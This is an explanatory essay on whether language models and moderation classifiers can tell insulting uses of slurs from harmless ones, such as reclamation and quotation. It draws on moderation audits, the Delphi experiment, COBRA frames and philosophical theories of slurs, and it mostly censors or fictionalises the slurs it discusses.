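# Can language models learn the context dependence of offense and insult?

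## How the same word can insult or not

A slur is a word that conventionally derogates people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a nationality, a sex or a sexual orientation. People also quote slurs in complaints, discuss them in classrooms and greet friends with them. Sometimes they use a slur aimed at their own group with pride, which linguists call reclamation. Social media platforms and AI companies need software to decide which texts to hide, remove or refuse to write, and most of that software is trained on large amounts of text, some of which people have judged. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way can learn to distinguish an attack from a greeting, or whether people must always label what counts as harm.

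### One greeting, several verdicts

When one Black American warmly says "Yo, my n-word, missed you" to another, most people who know the idiom hear affection. Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt (2017), who give this example in *Slurs, roles and power*, judge the same words more offensive when a White speaker says them just as warmly, whether the two people are close friends or strangers. Because offence requires someone to be offended, they base the comparison on an imagined listener without racist, sexist or homophobic views. Their ranking rests on intuition, and they say experiments should quantify it.

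Tone also affects how offensive the word is. "You are one useless n-word", said with contempt, is more offensive than the greeting, whichever speaker says it, and more offensive from the White speaker than from the Black one. A friendly tone therefore reduces the offence caused by an out-group speaker (someone outside the group the slur targets), but the same words are still less offensive from an in-group speaker.

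Some experimental evidence suggests that how offensive a word seems depends partly on the relationship between the speaker and the person addressed. In *Out of bounds* (O'Dea, Miller and colleagues, 2015), White observers rated situations in which a White person used the n-word toward a Black person. They found it less offensive between friends than between strangers, and rated the form ending in "-a" more mildly than the form ending in "-er". Because the raters were White bystanders, we can't infer from either result how the Black person would have taken it.

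Even what the word refers to can change with the person addressed. *Contextual determinants on the meaning of the N word* (Allan, 2016) discusses a scene in the film *Pulp Fiction* in which a Black gangster pays a White boxer to lose a fight and then calls him "my n-word". The gangster cannot be classifying the boxer by race, and seems instead to be telling him that he now belongs to the gangster.

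Using a word also differs from mentioning it. A speaker uses a word to say something with it, and mentions it when quoting or discussing it. An employee who tells a manager "he said 'yo, my n-word' to me" is quoting someone else's greeting. The distinction matters for counterspeech, meaning replies that refute or condemn hateful posts, because such replies often repeat the offensive words. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that language models at the time confused use with mention and flagged counterspeech as a result.

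However, a slur can still offend when it is mentioned rather than used. *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024) compared Italian slurs in a plain statement ("Y is an S") with the same slurs in three kinds of report: direct speech, a sentence with only the slur in quotation marks, and indirect speech with no quotation marks. All three made the slurs seem less offensive, but none removed the offence entirely. Slurs were perceived as more offensive in indirect speech than in direct speech, while ordinary insults were not. The paper hypothesises that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from a slur.

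Whether a word insults also depends on the audience. Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt point out that the same utterance before a mixed crowd will offend some listeners more than others, and a listener can also mishear. Allan describes a Black teacher in the Bronx who lost her job over calling a student "Negro". She said she was teaching the Spanish words for colours.

Allan sorts such circumstances into three kinds, which cover everything varied so far: the surrounding text, which shows what the speaker is talking about; the situation in which someone says the words, including what others know about the speaker; and the situation in which someone else interprets them. Sometimes the surrounding text is enough to show whether a word is an insult. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected posts containing slurs, and some of the b-words referred to actual dogs and some of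 the f-words to cigarettes, as in British slang. But the surrounding text often settles very little, and a reader who has only the text must guess the rest.

Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 2,622 Germans and Americans invented social media posts with varying senders, targets and messages. The type and severity of the message strongly affected people's judgments, but the identities of sender and target hardly did. The messages ranged from "Women are just different from men", which at most 5% of respondents in either country rated very or extremely hateful, to calls for killing people. The researchers wrote them to discriminate, vilify, insult or threaten, and none could be a greeting. The experiment did not test words that can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another, such as reclaimed slurs, so it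 does not show that the speaker's identity is unimportant for those words.

### Derogation, offence and removal

"Is this post offensive?" can stand for at least three questions: whether the speaker is disparaging someone, whether hearers take offence or would have reason to, and whether a platform should delete the text or a chatbot should refuse to write it. For an openly hostile slur, the answer is yes to the first two and usually to the third, which is presumably why people treat them as one question.

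Liu (2021), in *The Derogatory Force and the Offensiveness of Slurs*, collects cases in which a speaker derogates without offending or offends without derogating. Some Bostonians used "Monday" as a secret slur for Black people, which let them derogate someone within earshot without offending anyone. Liu notes that a code word offends more as more people understand it, and a police officer lost his job for calling the baseball player Carl Crawford "Monday". In a class at the New School in New York, a professor asked her students why the title of a documentary about James Baldwin had replaced the n-word, which Baldwin had used, with a milder term, and she said the word in asking. A White student took offence and protested, although the professor had derogated no one.

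Neither fact about that class determines whether a website should host a recording of it. People who recognise a post as hateful often want it left up. In the experiment by Munzert and colleagues, respondents found over 60% of the posts at least somewhat hateful, yet they wanted no action from the platform for 47% of the posts in the American sample and 37% in the German one. About 60% of participants rated the statement "Women should be punched in the face" very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52% wanted it deleted. Conversely, *Beyond the Conversation* (Moreno and Pérez-Navarro, 2021) argues that every occurrence of a slur is potentially harmful, even when it derogates nobody, and a moderator who accepts this has a reason to remove even friendly uses.

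The distinction affects how one should read tests of AI systems. Chance and colleagues asked their annotators, the people who label texts for training or testing a model, separate questions: whether the use was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether they would want a moderation system to report it if the author were in-group, and if the author were out-group. Most moderation software returns a single verdict. In a later audit, *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) had to count a text as "derogatory" whenever certain systems flagged it as unsafe, because those systems gave no more specific answer. One of them, Google's ShieldGemma, uses a hate speech policy that explicitly names racial slurs. If it flags a friendly greeting, the flag alone doesn't show whether it misclassified the speaker's intent or applied a rule against the word.

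### What the models are trained on and what they receive

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how abusive a text is. The most widely used has been Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which will close it at the end of 2026. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained a version of it. They first blanked out short stretches of text in about 4.6 billion comments and messages, mixed with general web text, and adjusted the model's internal numerical settings to make it better at restoring them. At this stage the model learns how words go together, without toxicity labels. They then trained it on 38 million records that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. For each text the model produced a number from 0 to 1, and the training procedure adjusted the settings to move that number toward the label.

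The labels concerned hearers more than speakers. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, so applying the label means predicting offence. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) add in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the annotation scheme was looser than the definition, since annotators could apply the label for rudeness alone or for the expected effect alone. A score of 0.8 does not correspond to the share of readers or annotators who would object to a comment, or to how severe the comment is.

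The classifier's input matters more for the greeting. The classifier receives only a short text, without its sender, its target or the conversation around it. The greeting gets the same score whether the speaker is Black or White, because the string of characters is the same. More training cannot change this, because a function of the text alone cannot return two answers for one text. At best, the model learns how annotators tend to label such a string when they also have to guess who wrote it.

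In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection. That collection contains slurs in hostile posts, song lyrics, novels and linguistics papers, mostly without a judgment of whether each use is offensive. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a typical sequence for an open language model: supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model learns people's judgments about what an assistant should say or refuse mainly in post-training.

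A language model's prompt can include much more than the disputed sentence, such as earlier messages, a note on who is speaking to whom, or a page of rules. Developers use this when they build guard models, which judge whether a text breaks a safety policy. ShieldGemma, as Chance and Chang describe it, takes a text and a written policy and returns the probability that the text violates the policy. The two greetings can therefore be different inputs to a language model if someone supplies the context that distinguishes them. If a platform supplies only the post, the model has as little context as the classifier.

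### Counting hits and misses

Researchers compare a model's labels with those of annotators. Suppose both have labelled the same 100 posts containing a slur.

| | Annotators: derogatory | Annotators: not derogatory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model lets it pass | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are derogatory, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of derogatory posts that the model flagged, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. Flagging the 20 harmless posts is over-flagging, and missing the other 10 derogatory posts is under-flagging. F1 combines precision and recall into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 0.67 here.

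A crude model can have a misleadingly high F1. One that flags every post containing a slur would have a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.57, even though it treats every use of a slur alike. Cohen's kappa reveals this problem by correcting for chance agreement. In the table, the model and annotators agree on 70 of 100 posts, but a model that flagged half the posts at random would agree with them on about 50. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The model that flags everything gets 0. The same calculation can measure how well two annotators agree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges and allows for skipped questions. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chance and colleagues consider an alpha of 0.80 high.

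### What it would mean to learn the difference

A model might represent the difference between insulting and harmless uses of a word and still answer badly. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every word or part of a word, and the answer comes from the state at the last position. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, on these states to test whether they carry a piece of information. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread*, using six open language models and German texts written by people or by AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked them the wrong way round. On a different task, judging whether statements with and without negation were true, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model. Several models answered this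 task poorly before post-training, which then repaired their answers. Laubrock did not test slurs, so the results show only that a gap between a model's internal states and its answers can occur, and that later training can widen or close it.

In a stricter sense, a model has learned the distinction only if its verdicts follow it. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned? (2026)* tests this on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with 72 sentences that use a misogynistic slur and 72 that condemn the use of one. The slur was masked so that it could not serve as a cue. A fairly simple statistical classifier flagged 58 of the 72 attacks and none of the condemnations, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.81. It had only a handful of cues, such as "mat bolo" ("don't say") and "galat" ("wrong"), so the result doesn't show how it would classify a sarcastic condemnation that contains none of them.

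That doubt leads to the most demanding meaning, that a model applies the distinction reliably to words, phrasings and communities that its training did not cover. Success on material close to the training data is little guarantee of this. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but reversed on chat messages. With slurs, performance already varies between communities. All the systems that Chance and Chang audited did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed, and a score averaged over several slurs would hide this variation.

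## Three answers to the question

Some researchers expect that a model given enough text and human judgments will learn when a word is insulting. Others think a model can learn the pattern, but that text often omits facts needed to decide, such as who is speaking to whom, so someone must supply them. A third group holds that harm depends partly on whose standard applies, which no amount of text can settle. Much of the work behind these answers concerns moral judgment or offensive remarks in general, so applying it to slurs requires a further inference.

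### Learning from use and examples

Delphi is a language model that predicts people's moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated White Americans doing paid online tasks. Delphi returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing one to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing one to please a child. Some of the training examples were social media posts rewritten as acts of saying something, each paired with a verdict based on whether annotators had found the post offensive.

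They give two reasons for using examples instead of rules. General rules conflict in real cases, as when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, and there may be no conclusive way to resolve the conflict. Researchers who choose the rules also build in more of their own values than researchers who collect many people's verdicts. Applied to insults, the argument runs:

1. Whether a word insults depends on regularities in how people use it and react to it.
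2. People's writing, together with their verdicts on it, records those regularities, including exceptions that a short list of rules would miss.
3. A model trained on enough varied examples learns the regularities and applies them to new cases.
4. A model can therefore learn when a word insults without anyone writing a rule for each context.

Delphi mainly supports the third premise. On situations held back from training, its answers matched the annotators' labels 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was given no examples. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data and kept improving as the data grew. It was also tested on 259 situations written to show how added details change a verdict. Its verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, but matched the size of the shift only 74.5% of the time. After further training on 100 examples of hateful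 and harmless posts, Delphi detected hate speech about 4% to 6% better than the models it was built from.

Because the test situations came from the same collections as the training data, the 92.8% shows only that Delphi learned these annotators' verdicts, not that it could learn another community's from the same examples. Delphi answered "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is also weak evidence of how well current general models judge such situations without such training.

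A contrast between swearing and slurs suggests that training examples matter. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss an earlier test in which four models handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but classified most harmless reclaimed slurs as hateful. Their explanation is that training data contains plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly slurs. If so, more examples of friendly slurs should help. But they doubt that scarcity explains everything, since classifiers also misclassify African American English, a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data.

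Jiang and colleagues hold a qualified version of this view. They accept that a model trained on a crowd's verdicts inherits the crowd's prejudices. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they want to "work from both ends", learning from common verdicts but also using principles of justice to correct them.

The view would be wrong if models still confused greetings with attacks whenever the phrasing was new, even when they had many examples of a community's speech and the facts its members rely on. Failure on a community that barely appears in the training data would not refute it.

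### Facts missing from the text

"Your English is very good" is a compliment from a language teacher to a student. From a White man to a non-White colleague, it can imply that people who look like the colleague don't usually speak English well. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, use this example to argue that software should judge a remark together with a description of the situation, the speaker and the listener. Their work supports the following argument:

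1. Whether a remark insults often depends on who is speaking, who is listening and how they are related, and the words need not reveal any of this.
2. A model that receives only the words must give the same verdict either way.
3. However well a model has learned the pattern, it will therefore misjudge some cases unless someone supplies the missing facts.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues took 1,000 remarks from a website that collects microaggressions, everyday slights that the speaker may not intend. They had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, write an offensive and a harmless context for each remark. They kept 344 combinations of remark and context on which three annotators agreed, half of them offensive. They tested GPT-3.5 and two sizes of CHARM, a model they had trained on other remarks with explanations by GPT-3.5, on these combinations. The last column below is calculated from the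 reported accuracy and the even split.

| Model | Context supplied | Accuracy | Offensive cases flagged | Harmless cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | no | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| CHARM, 3 billion parameters | no | 50.0% | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 55.2% | 99.4% | 11.0% |
| CHARM, 3 billion parameters | yes | 66.5% | 98.8% | 34.2% |
| CHARM, 11 billion parameters | yes | 71.4% | 96.5% | 46.3% |

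The 50% result without context follows from the design, because each remark appears once as offensive and once as harmless. With context, even the best model flagged over half of the harmless cases as offensive, so it often failed to use the deciding facts it was given. When a professor praised someone as "articulate", GPT-3.5 took the remark to imply that people of colour usually aren't, although nothing in the context mentioned race.

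The experiment can't show how often missing facts matter in ordinary posts, because the researchers chose remarks that were easy to take in two ways. They also worked from an American perspective and selected annotators with a qualification test, which probably made the verdicts more uniform than the public's would be.

Sabadin and colleagues give an example that contains no offensive word. The message "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old, could come from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise. A platform might know which of them sent it, but with reclaimed slurs it often won't know whether the author belongs to the group. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge the same posts for in-group and out-group authors in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, and they note that establishing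 group membership is sometimes impossible. Guessing is not an obvious solution either. Zhou and colleagues declined on ethical grounds to infer the demographics of the people who wrote or read the statements.

Two findings would count against this view. One is that people judge real posts just as well from the text alone, because the surrounding words usually reveal who the speaker is. The other is that accurate facts about the speaker do not improve a capable model's judgments.

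### Whose standard applies

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, first presented Delphi with a public demonstration that drew over four million queries. Much of the criticism in the press concerned particular answers. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the task itself, and call any such model unsafe "at any accuracy". Their argument is roughly this:

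1. A moral judgment is about how things ought to be, so a system that issues such judgments reinforces norms, even if its makers only meant to describe opinion.
2. A model trained on people's verdicts can at best reproduce the verdicts of the people who supplied them, at the time they did so.
3. A verdict is not correct because it is common.
4. Societies work out their norms through debate, so people must be able to contest a judgment and hold someone responsible for it.
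5. A model's verdict allows neither, so greater accuracy cannot make the model an adequate judge.

They illustrate the third premise with a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but anyone could check it by weighing the ox. Moral questions have no such check. In parts of Europe, the majority holds prejudices against Roma people, which a model could learn from its annotators. On the fourth premise, they point out that the crowdworkers whose judgments trained Delphi neither control nor know about the new judgments it produces.

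How far this carries over to slurs depends on which question the model is used to answer. Whether a speaker is disparaging someone is largely a fact about the speaker, and a majority of annotators can get it wrong. Whether hearers have reason to take offence and whether a platform should remove the post are questions about norms. Suppose half of a community welcomes the reclaimed f-word and half wants it gone. A model that predicts an even split describes the community accurately, but a moderator still has to decide whether to remove posts that use the word.

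Jiang and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that Delphi predicts the judgments of particular American participants and is not fit to guide decisions. They add that research in law, anthropology and psychology finds important similarities between people's moral systems, so there may be widely shared norms for a model to learn.

The Delphi researchers' own test for bias gives some support to Talat and colleagues, however. They asked Delphi whether members of 213 social groups have various human rights, and counted every denial as an error. Delphi made such errors in 1.3% of cases, and in 0.7% after the researchers added corrected answers to queries from the public demonstration. To count these as errors, the researchers had to assume that every group has every right on the list, a standard they took from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than from crowdworkers.

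A platform cannot avoid judging posts, since leaving a post up is also a decision. Talat and colleagues would rather have models assist people, with safeguards that, like seat belts, work without any understanding of ethics. A person would then remain accountable for the decision, but would still need a standard for judging what is offensive.

If people from different groups reached the same verdicts once they knew the same facts, platforms would have little need to choose between standards. The argument would lose most of its practical importance for insults, although Talat and colleagues would still insist that a consensus can be wrong.

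### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, also conclude that no quantity of text is enough, but their argument concerns understanding and has nothing to do with whose standard should govern:

1. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and that intention is about something outside language.
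2. Text contains only the expressions.
3. A system trained only to predict text therefore lacks the information it would need to learn meaning.

Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded English speakers and learns to predict their replies. They concede that it could imitate small talk, which mainly serves a social function and only needs to be coherent. But they argue that it would fail if one of the speakers, chased by a bear, asked how to make a weapon from sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

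An imitator could convincingly produce social talk that uses a slur, such as "Yo, my n-word, missed you." Interpreting it is harder because, on Bender and Koller's account, a listener works out what a speaker means from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

One can accept this argument and reject Talat and colleagues', or the reverse. A platform whose model could identify exactly what every speaker intended would still have to decide whose objections should count, and a model that couldn't recognise a friendly intention would be useless even in a society with one undisputed standard. Talat and colleagues cite Bender and Koller only for the point that language models lack communicative intent, and so cannot take part in moral debate.

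Critics mostly attack the first premise. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, hold that meaning comes from how concepts relate to one another, so finding out whether a model has any requires examining its internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another reply, that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and models trained on that community's text may inherit the connection. The same survey reports that in 2022 about half of language-processing researchers thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts Bender and Koller's conclusion if meaning is a relation to something outside language, but warns against citing it as evidence of a fixable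 fault in particular models.

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, which limits its bearing on insults more than these replies do. Toxicity classifiers, Delphi and today's assistants also learn from people's judgments, which carry some information about how hearers react. Bender and Koller make the testable prediction that a system trained on text alone would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. It would be evidence against them if such a system followed speakers' intentions in unfamiliar situations as well as people do.

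### Where the answers part

The answers differ first on what a model has to learn. If a slur's offence comes from a convention attached to the word, the model has to learn the convention and its exceptions. If it comes from the speaker's standing towards the target, the model has to learn about social relations, and it will learn them badly from examples that omit the speaker.

In their audit of eight moderation and general-purpose models, Chance and Chang found that none reliably agreed with community members about reclaimed slurs, and that definitions in the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Someone who expects learning to succeed can attribute these results to a lack of examples, while someone who stresses missing facts can attribute them to posts that don't identify their authors. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give the same model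 the same post with and without the missing facts and measure how much its performance changes.

Agreement among informed judges also matters, because it gives a model a definite target. The model's mistakes then come from a failure to learn or from missing information. If judges still disagree after learning who spoke to whom, someone has to decide whose judgment counts. A written policy can record that decision, but if it allows reclaimed slurs and forbids hostile ones, the model still has to distinguish between them.

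## Where theories of slurs locate the offence

A model can learn what makes a slur offensive only if something definite makes it so, and philosophers of language disagree about what that is. Some put the offence in the word's meaning. Others put it in the people who habitually use the word, in a ban on saying it, or in its sound and spelling. Their theories are about human speakers and hearers, so any implications for a learner, whether a child or a machine, have to be inferred.

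### One sentence through the tests

In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, Stojnić and Lepore (2025) summarise their book *Inflammatory Language* using a fictional slur, which lets them avoid printing real ones. In the Harry Potter novels, "mudblood" is a vicious word for a witch or wizard whose parents have no magic, and "muggle-born" is the neutral one. Someone who says "Hermione is a mudblood" classifies Hermione as muggle-born and disparages her and everyone else who is muggle-born.

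A slur can offend even when the sentence doesn't say that anyone belongs to the group. "Hermione is not a mudblood" still disparages muggle-born people, whereas "Mary is not Italian" calls nobody Italian. "Is Hermione a mudblood?" and "If Hermione is a mudblood, she won't be invited" don't assert that she is one, but both still sound bigoted. The report "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood" is less clear, since a listener might blame Draco, the speaker who chose to repeat his word, or both. Even "'Mudblood' has eight letters", which applies the word to no one, would make many people uncomfortable if the slur were real. Stojnić and Lepore call this persistence hyperprojectivity, and find it remarkable because quotation normally suspends every kind of meaning a word has.

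Slurs for the same group also differ in force. Competent speakers argue over which of two slurs for women is worse, without either side misunderstanding the words. Some uses don't derogate at all, such as when two Black friends greet each other with a slur for Black people.

### How offensive people find these sentences

Philosophers usually judge such examples by their own intuitions, but Carrus and Panzeri (2016), in *Slurs and Negation*, asked 132 Italian students. The students first rated single words from 1 (not at all offensive) to 7 (extremely offensive). The words were eight slurs, their neutral counterparts, eight ordinary insults such as "idiot", and eight harmless words such as "tenant". The students then imagined overhearing strangers say sentences that each contained one of these words, and rated how offensive each speaker had been.

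| Where the word appears | Slurs | Ordinary insults |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| In a question | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| After "if" | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| In an indirect report | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| Under negation | 3.05 | 2.19 |

The neutral counterparts scored 1.73 on their own. Questions and conditionals hardly lowered the ratings for slurs, as most philosophers would expect. Negation lowered them much more, which no theory had predicted. Carrus and Panzeri suspected that the students heard "Leo is not an f-word" as an objection to the slur, so they asked another 100 students to finish such sentences. A third of the continuations corrected the word ("he is homosexual") instead of denying that Leo belonged to the group, and for a slur against Chinese people the share was 49%.

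The first row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it is about the word and they are about the speaker. Comparing the sentences with one another is safer, but the results for ordinary insults are odd. Asking whether Leo is an idiot shouldn't insult anyone, yet the students found it about as offensive as asking a question that contains a slur. Ratings like these probably reflect coarse language as well as disparagement.

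Researchers have studied reported slurs more closely. *That's what he said* (Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio, 2018) describes three online studies in Italian, also with a 7-point scale, which were published in full as *How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019). Participants in the first study rated single words and found slurs more offensive than other insults. In the second, they rated plain statements such as "Peter is an S", and the order reversed. Slurs were less offensive in these statements than alone, while insults were more offensive. The researchers' explanation is that a slur in a statement also tells the listener which group Peter belongs to, whereas an insult only evaluates him. In the third study, participants compared "Peter is an S" with "Sue said that Peter is an S", and rated the report less offensive than the direct statement but still offensive.

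That result is a problem both for theories on which repeating a slur is as bad as using one and for theories on which the reporter is blameless. But it concerns offence, and a speaker can derogate someone without offending anyone. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, imagines two homophobic friends, one of whom calls a third man the f-word to his face. The man barely understands English, has never heard the word and will never meet anyone who could explain it. Nobody is ever offended, but the speaker has still derogated him. Jeshion concludes that a theory of slurs must explain derogation, which rating scales do not measure, as well as offence.

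### Derogation as part of the meaning

The most direct explanation is that a slur insults people because of what it means. In *Inflammatory Content*, Hom (2025) defends a version of this view that he developed partly with Robert May. On their account, someone who calls a person by a slur for Chinese people says that the person deserves a negative moral judgment just for being Chinese. Nobody deserves that, so the slur is true of no one, and a bigot who applies it says something false. Hom considers this a considerable advantage. If a slur meant the same as its neutral counterpart, "all African Americans are n-words" would be as trivially true as "all African Americans are African Americans", and the racist would know something that the anti-racist wrongly denies.

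Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, repeats an objection to Hom and May's theory that slurs are true of no one. A concentration camp commandant tells a war crimes court that he never killed any Jews, but uses a slur for them. On Hom and May's theory, his statement is true, so nobody could charge him with perjury. Nunberg also doubts that people who use slurs are usually asserting anything about the group. For example, a man who uses a slur for the owners of a Chinese restaurant when he tells his wife he'll pick up dinner there is making a statement about dinner, not about Chinese people.

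Negation seems to be a problem for the theory, since denying that someone has a bad property shouldn't disparage anyone. Hom replies that hearers can't understand even a negated sentence without sorting people by the racist's concept, which is disturbing in itself. A speaker who uses the concept also implies that it is a proper way to sort people. This reply also works for questions, conditionals and reports, but not for "'Mudblood' has eight letters", which hearers can understand without sorting anyone. For cases closer to that one, Hom appeals to what he calls linguistic ventriloquism, where people use quotation as an excuse to say a slur, for the thrill of it or to insult someone deniably. Bigotry is so common that hearers have reason to suspect this even when the speaker means no harm.

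Some philosophers think slurs have derogatory content that the speaker doesn't assert. One theory compares this content to the contrast suggested by "but". "Anna is wealthy but a Republican" suggests a contrast between being wealthy and being a Republican, and the suggestion remains even if someone denies the whole sentence. Another theory treats the content as a presupposition, like the assumption in "John stopped smoking" that he used to smoke. "Mary said that John stopped smoking" doesn't commit the speaker to John's ever having smoked, so the presupposition theory fits the lower ratings for reported slurs rather well.

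Nunberg argues, against all these theories, that no suitable content exists. Philosophers often say that "boche", a First World War slur for Germans, means or implies that Germans are cruel. But "the boches are cruel" doesn't sound redundant, as "toadies are obsequious" does, and "he's a boche, but he's not cruel" isn't a contradiction. Nunberg also traces the images that one slur for Jews has evoked over time, including Christ-killers, international bankers, wild-eyed radicals and, in the 1930s, people with a devious talent for basketball. The stereotype kept changing, but nobody would say the word's meaning changed each time.

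If Hom is right, a learner has to acquire a slur's meaning but may not have to understand it. Hom compares slurs with "water", a word people can use competently while knowing almost nothing about water's chemistry, but concedes that extending the comparison to slurs takes further argument. If the comparison holds, a model could apply a slur to the group it targets, and recognise when others do, while poorly understanding what it means.

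### Contempt and perspective

Jeshion holds that a slur has three components when someone uses it as a weapon. It picks out the same group as the neutral word, it expresses contempt for people because they belong to that group, and it presents membership as what they fundamentally are. Only the first component affects whether a sentence is true. Jeshion compares a slur to the neutral word with "goddamn" in front of it, or to the neutral word said in a contemptuous tone. This makes it less puzzling that a slur still offends in a negated sentence, since adding "not" doesn't change the tone.

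Joseph Hedger had argued that slurs have only expressive content. Adam Croom objected that this can't explain why speakers apply each slur so consistently to one group, or how members of that group can use it among themselves without offence. Jeshion's first component answers the first objection. Jeshion treats the friendly uses as further meanings that the word has acquired.

Stojnić and Lepore argue against expressive theories of slurs by testing whether a speaker can coherently deny the attitude a word is supposed to express. A person who angrily says "That goddamned dog is barking again!" can't coherently add that the dog is a pleasure. But Stojnić and Lepore think a person can coherently say "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!", which would be strange if the slur expressed contempt.

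Jeshion replies that contempt is a way of regarding people as lower. It involves no particular feeling, and people can hold others in contempt without knowing it. Contempt is also compatible with praise, so Jeshion sees no difficulty in an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in which a speaker uses a slur for Hispanic people while saying how glad she is to have so many of them at the school, because they bring the best food. One can look down on people and enjoy their cooking. But to Jeshion, professions of love and respect sound incoherent after a slur, as though the speaker were grabbing for an excuse. The two sides disagree about how the same sentences sound, and Jeshion suspects this is partly because the slur is fictional, since the incoherence is easier to hear with real ones. Ratings from ordinary speakers would be better evidence than either side's intuitions.

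On an expressive theory, a language model has to associate a slur with contempt as well as with a group. It doesn't need to share the contempt, only to learn that speakers use the word to express it. Hostile posts provide plenty of evidence of this, but the contempt is harder to learn from a polite bigot, because the words around the slur are all friendly.

On Camp's theory, a speaker who uses a slur signals allegiance to a perspective on the group, a way of thinking about its members that makes some features stand out and some reactions seem fitting. This is broader than Jeshion's theory, because the perspective can include disgust, fear or amused dismissal, while Jeshion allows only contempt in its many forms. Jeshion reports that Stojnić and Lepore object that a slur can also bring to mind who coined it, what it sounds like and who held power over whom. If Camp widened the perspective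 to include all that, every disagreement about how bad a slur is would become a disagreement about its meaning. On Camp's theory, a learner would have to pick up the bigot's habits of attention and interpretation, which text shows mostly through what bigots say next.

### The people whose word it is

Nunberg thinks that slurs have no special meaning and are "derogative because they're the words that racists use". On his view, "the krauts won the cup" means exactly what "the Germans won the cup" means. A slur is the customary name for a group among people who look down on it, and a speaker who picks the slur over the standard name signals affiliation with those people. Similarly, a reader who finds "crummy" in a formal letter asks why the writer departed from the expected word.

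The signal comes from the choice of word, so it remains when the sentence is negative, a question or a supposition. The theory also explains why there can be several slurs for one group, since different sets of bigots have their own words. Nunberg puts many other expressions in the same class, such as "commie", "flack" for a publicist, and "death tax", the American right's name for the estate tax. He adds that most people who use slurs do so among themselves, out of their targets' hearing, and often to show what sort of people they themselves are. Adolescent boys who use the f-word are mainly showing off their masculinity to one another.

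The theory explains quotation less well. A witness who repeats a slur in court hasn't chosen it over the standard name and so isn't signalling an affiliation, but the word may still hurt. Stojnić and Lepore raise a related difficulty for theories that rely on what hearers infer from a speaker's choice of words. Speakers can normally cancel such inferences by disclaiming them, but a disclaimer doesn't make a slur inoffensive.

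On this theory, a learner needs social knowledge that large collections of text might supply. If racist forums use one word for a group and newspapers use another, a model trained on both can learn which kinds of people use each word. It can learn this only as far as the text shows what kind of person wrote it, and a single post with no author attached shows little about that.

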